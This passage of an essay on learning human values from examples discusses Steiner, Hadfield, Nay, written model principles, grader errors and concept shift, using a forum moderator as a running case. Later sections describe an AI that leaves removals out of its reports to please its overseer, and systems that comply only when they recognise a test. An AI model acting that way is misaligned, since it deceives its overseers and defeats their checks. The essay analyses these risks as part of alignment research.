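*How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) recounts Charlie Steiner's failed attempts to build on his earlier essay, which asked whether few-shot learning can teach AI right from wrong. In the design he had considered, one algorithm learns to predict the world from unlabelled data. Another takes examples of good behaviour and learns which predicted states resemble them. The system then acts to bring about the states that most resemble the examples. Steiner objects that human values are a very small target, and many other concepts fit the examples about as well.

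A suitable prior makes some concepts easier to learn. Steiner suggests that you could get an ancient Roman to pick out horses using gestures and broken Latin, even though a computer program for recognising horses might be enormous. Potassium-40 is physically simpler but would take far longer to explain, because the Roman has no concept close to it. A dislike of advertising is presumably easier for a language model to learn, because the model already has a concept close to it.

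But even with a good prior, the description that fits the examples best is "the things the humans would give as examples". People can mistake a realistic plastic strawberry for a real one, so a learner that matches their labels perfectly will accept plastic strawberries that fool them. Steiner hoped to avoid this by having the learner treat each example as an attempt to point at something and look for what the person meant. The learner would then need to distinguish the person from the whole process that produces the labels, which turned out to be another problem of the same kind. He concluded that a system has to understand people from the start and cannot have this skill added later. Language models are closer to meeting that requirement than the design he criticised, since they learn about people before anyone shows them the examples.

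Whether examples can teach right from wrong also depends on what counts as generalising well. A model that has seen many human answers to moral questions might only need to predict answers to similar questions. Researchers can test this with ordinary posts from the forum that the model has not seen.

It might instead have to answer questions unlike any it has seen. Suppose a program learns to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary. The number 21 is 10101, which has five digits, like 20. But 33 is 100001, which has six digits, more than any of the examples. The program could get every familiar number right without having learned that a sixth digit is possible.

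The hardest task is to give better answers than the people who supplied the labels. Programs have learned video games from human demonstrations and then outplayed humans, but a game has a score that reveals the demonstrators' mistakes, and moral questions don't. To correct the moderator's treatment of clumsy English, a model needs some idea of what she was trying to do, and it can get better at predicting her labels without learning that.

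One hopeful reply is to have the model find every reasonable generalisation, invent cases where these give different answers, and ask people about those cases. One question would then settle the choice between links and selling. The method works less well for remote situations, where people contradict themselves, protect their self-image, or answer without enough thought. The model may be most uncertain about these situations, in which case it would treat unreliable answers as its strongest evidence.

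### Communities and courts as the source of the standard

Both the optimists and their critics mostly assume that values are in people's heads and that the task is to extract them. Gillian Hadfield, whose work on norms inspired the café and debate experiments, rejects this. In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, she argues that groups settle what is acceptable through shared processes, from courts to a conversation about who left the milk out in the office kitchen. On her account, a norm is the pattern that results, and it changes as the group does. Collecting preferences or giving a model a list of principles would therefore capture the pattern only at one moment.

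She wants AI systems to have the ability that people use when they arrive somewhere new. Her example of a system without it is an image generator that has learned that pictures showing only white men are bad, and so draws German soldiers of 1943 who aren't all white men. A human designer would know better or would ask what the pictures were for, since a history professor and the creator of a musical might want different things.

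In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) define normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour and adjust. Their theory starts from punishment, because people avoid what they can predict others will punish. A group also needs a way to decide what is punishable, and a good system keeps its rulings predictable while allowing them to change. For example, a new law can require seatbelts without disrupting daily life. Wynn and colleagues add that norms can shift within a single episode of repeated interaction, which is much faster than developers retrain models.

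On this account, the moderator's twelve decisions are evidence about a practice that may already have changed. The assistant should keep watching, and when members argue over a post, it should wait for the ruling. That seems right for a forum, but it is incomplete as an account of values, because communities have reliably punished people for things that were not wrong. Hadfield's framework can describe how such a community changes its mind, but an AI system that learned only from sanctions would have no reason of its own to support the change. The café experiments also suggest that current models have only part of the ability this kind of learning requires, since even the best usually missed something about a norm unless the researchers stated it.

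John Nay, who works on computational analysis of law, proposes law as a more formal source. In *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, he argues that lawyers have long had to direct others without being able to foresee every case. A rule such as "do not drive more than 60 miles per hour" is clear but fails the driver taking a dying passenger to hospital. A standard such as "drive reasonably" covers that driver, but courts have to give it meaning by applying it to one case after another and publishing their reasons.

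Nay would turn this record into training data. Each item would describe a situation, the available actions, the one someone chose, and whether a court found that it met the standard. His main example is fiduciary duty, which obliges someone with more power or information, such as an investment adviser, to act in a client's interest. Any gains from the relationship belong to the client unless the parties agree otherwise, so an adviser who wants a share must disclose the opportunity and ask. Nay thinks AI systems that know more than their users should learn to do the same. He also suggests training them on lawyers' feedback, and notes that the United States has over 1.3 million lawyers.

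A precedent is a better example than a forum decision in one respect, because it usually comes with an explanation of which features mattered. Nay also values courts because they can resolve disputes, whereas no authority can rule on a superintelligent system's ethical reasoning. He concludes that law is the only legitimate source of societal values for such systems. That conclusion is too strong, because law permits a great deal of cruelty and dishonesty, and its authority comes partly from values that people use to criticise it. Cases that reach a court are also an unusual sample, since people seldom litigate what everyone finds obvious. Following the spirit of a law also requires inferring what lawmakers were trying to achieve, which leaves much of the original problem unsolved.

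### Written principles with reasons

In practice, developers write down much of the standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) objects that most alignment methods train systems to comply with company policies rather than to serve broad societal interests. This objection concerns who writes the standard, but whoever writes it also has to convey what they mean.

OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company wants them to consider what a user probably intends, not just the literal wording of a request, and it gives reasons for many of its rules.

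Reasons can settle cases that examples and rules alone leave open. For example, the moderator might write "no advertising" and add "because readers need to trust that advice is disinterested".

| New post | The twelve decisions | "No advertising" | The same, with the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longtime member links to a shop that stocks a part | Open | Keep | Keep |
| A member recommends her brother's shop, with a link | Open | Open | Remove, or ask her to mention her brother |
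| A member praises a shop that gives him a discount for doing so, without a link | Open | Open | Remove |

The reason covers the brother's shop, although the moderator may never have thought of that case. But nearly everyone who recommends a bicycle shop has some attachment to it, and "disinterested" doesn't settle how much is too much. Two examples of past decisions, one about a shop's occasional customer and another about its former employee, would clarify the limit better than another paragraph of policy. Examples also help when principles conflict, as honesty and care do when someone asks for an opinion on their bad poem.

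Hadfield makes a similar complaint about constitutional AI and its written principles. A phrase such as "due process" survives for centuries because it is vague, and it works because courts decide what it requires. If a company publishes principles without a way to settle disputes over them, the model has to settle those disputes itself. Different models can then reach different verdicts from the same principle, as they often did with the lists of preferences that Clifford and colleagues studied. *Alignment is social*, the abstract for Hadfield's ICML talk, proposes training models to justify their behaviour in debate and having human juries oversee it.

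Examples could also reveal that people don't follow the policies they write. If the moderator says her policy is meant to keep advice disinterested, but she has kept every post by a friend who owns a shop, she needs to correct either the policy or her past decisions. A model would need both the policy and the decisions to detect this conflict. From the decisions alone, it would learn to favour her friends.

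### Whether there is a standard to infer

The comparison with value learning requires that people's values, like the moderator's standard, exist to be discovered. The moderator can rule on the longtime member's link. Even if she makes up her mind on the spot, the model's answer can be checked against her ruling.

It is less clear what would play this part for human values. Barnett and MIRI disagree partly because they use "human values" in two senses. It can mean what people say when asked, which GPT-4 can roughly supply. It can also mean what they would conclude after far more thought and knowledge than anyone has had, and nobody can check an answer against that. Steiner had the same problem when he tried to describe people in detail and found that no part of the description was "the values". He compares goodness to the word "heap". What people call a heap varies with context, and nobody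 feels obliged to find the essence of heaps, but people do expect goodness to have an essence.

A narrower target avoids some of these problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends aligning a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant rather than with one person's preferences or all of human morality. Carlsmith similarly wants systems that follow instructions safely and leave decisions about the long-term future to people. Users, employers and courts already judge whether assistants have behaved properly, so examples can illustrate an existing standard. The forum example is a better model of teaching a system to do a job than of teaching it what is good.

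### Whether the labels are good evidence

People who grade a model's answers for a developer are usually doing a job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that when they compare answers, they typically apply criteria that suit the task rather than express what they would want as users. Their labels can therefore be good evidence of the developer's guidelines but poor evidence of the graders' own values.

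The labels also contain the graders' mistakes. Suppose the moderator grades 1,000 of an assistant's decisions about posts. She applies her real standard to 950 of them but is unfairly hard on the other 50 posts, which are in clumsy English. A model that has learned her standard agrees with 950 of her grades, while one that has learned how she actually grades agrees with all 1,000, so training that rewards agreement favours the second model.

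Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, warned of a related danger in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure than at getting what they want. A system might lower the number of reported crimes, for example, without preventing crime. Steiner's plastic strawberries illustrate a similar problem, but the systems Christiano describes create the misleading examples themselves. A learner that only sorts posts can copy the moderator's errors, but a model that also writes her a nightly report on what it removed, and scores higher when she is satisfied, can learn to cause errors by leaving out the removals she would question.

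A few-shot experiment does not reproduce the pressure to learn the grader's standard, because the model gets no reward for reading twelve examples in a prompt. But the model may already have been through training that applied this pressure. Experiments that count correct labels cannot detect whether it has learned the grader's standard as a result, because a model that has done so does well on them.

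### Whether it will carry over to new situations

Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal. His example, in the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), is the ether, the medium in which physicists once thought light travelled. When physicists gave up the ether, they did not have to discard all of the older physics, but they had to fit its results into a new framework. A goal stated in terms of the ether would also have had to be restated in that framework.

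*Communicating concepts in value learning* observes that examples and counterexamples cannot cover most of a very large space of possible actions, so adding more examples helps only up to a point. The forum has a small space of possible actions, and its moderator will still be there to rule on new cases. A powerful system might act in situations that nobody has described, and too fast for anyone to rule on them first.

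How much this matters depends on what the system does with the standard. Carlsmith notes that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make and are still reliable enough for many uses. An assistant that misjudges one advertisement in a hundred is a good assistant. But if an advertiser tries 500 versions of the same advertisement, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. A system that searches for the plan that scores highest on its inferred standard will likewise tend to find plans whose scores are too high.

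Yudkowsky and Soares give an extreme example in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that has every human desire except the desire for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't think this would really happen. Carlsmith accepts that nearly right values could be disastrous under such extreme optimisation, so he would rather build systems that decline to seize control than systems anyone would trust with control. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on a strange, smarter-than-human system to decline.

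### Whether the system will act on it

A few-shot experiment mostly doesn't test whether a model is motivated to follow the standard it infers. The model can learn the moderator's standard from twelve examples, and it applies that standard to the extent that earlier training has made it follow prompts. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the model has learned the standard and has some tendency to apply it when the task is only to supply a label and nothing else is at stake.

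In a published exchange with Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts a story psychologists tell about a child whose parents punish stealing. The child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Most children develop at least some real aversion to theft, and a few learn only to avoid detection. As long as the parents are watching, both lessons lead to the same behaviour. They are confounded in the same way as links and selling, except that the child may know whether it is being watched.

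*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training on scored behaviour is set up to teach AI systems that pursue goals to pass evaluations rather than to follow the standard, because the score depends on what evaluators detect. A system that can recognise a test may then comply only during tests. The paper recommends treating improvements in measured compliance as signs that a system has become better at passing evaluations until researchers can rule this out. This rule is severe, because a system that had really learned the standard could not show it through behaviour alone. But the paper is right that compliant behaviour doesn't distinguish such a system from one that has only learned to pass.

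Its remedy is to make the clearest prohibitions impossible to break, and to rely on trained dispositions and human oversight only for cases that need judgement. Hadfield's account of human groups gives this some support, since it explains order among agents who need not care about the rules for their own sake. Before her holiday, the moderator could similarly let the assistant hide posts but not delete them or ban anyone. The assistant would still have to judge the longtime member's link, but she could restore the post when she came back.
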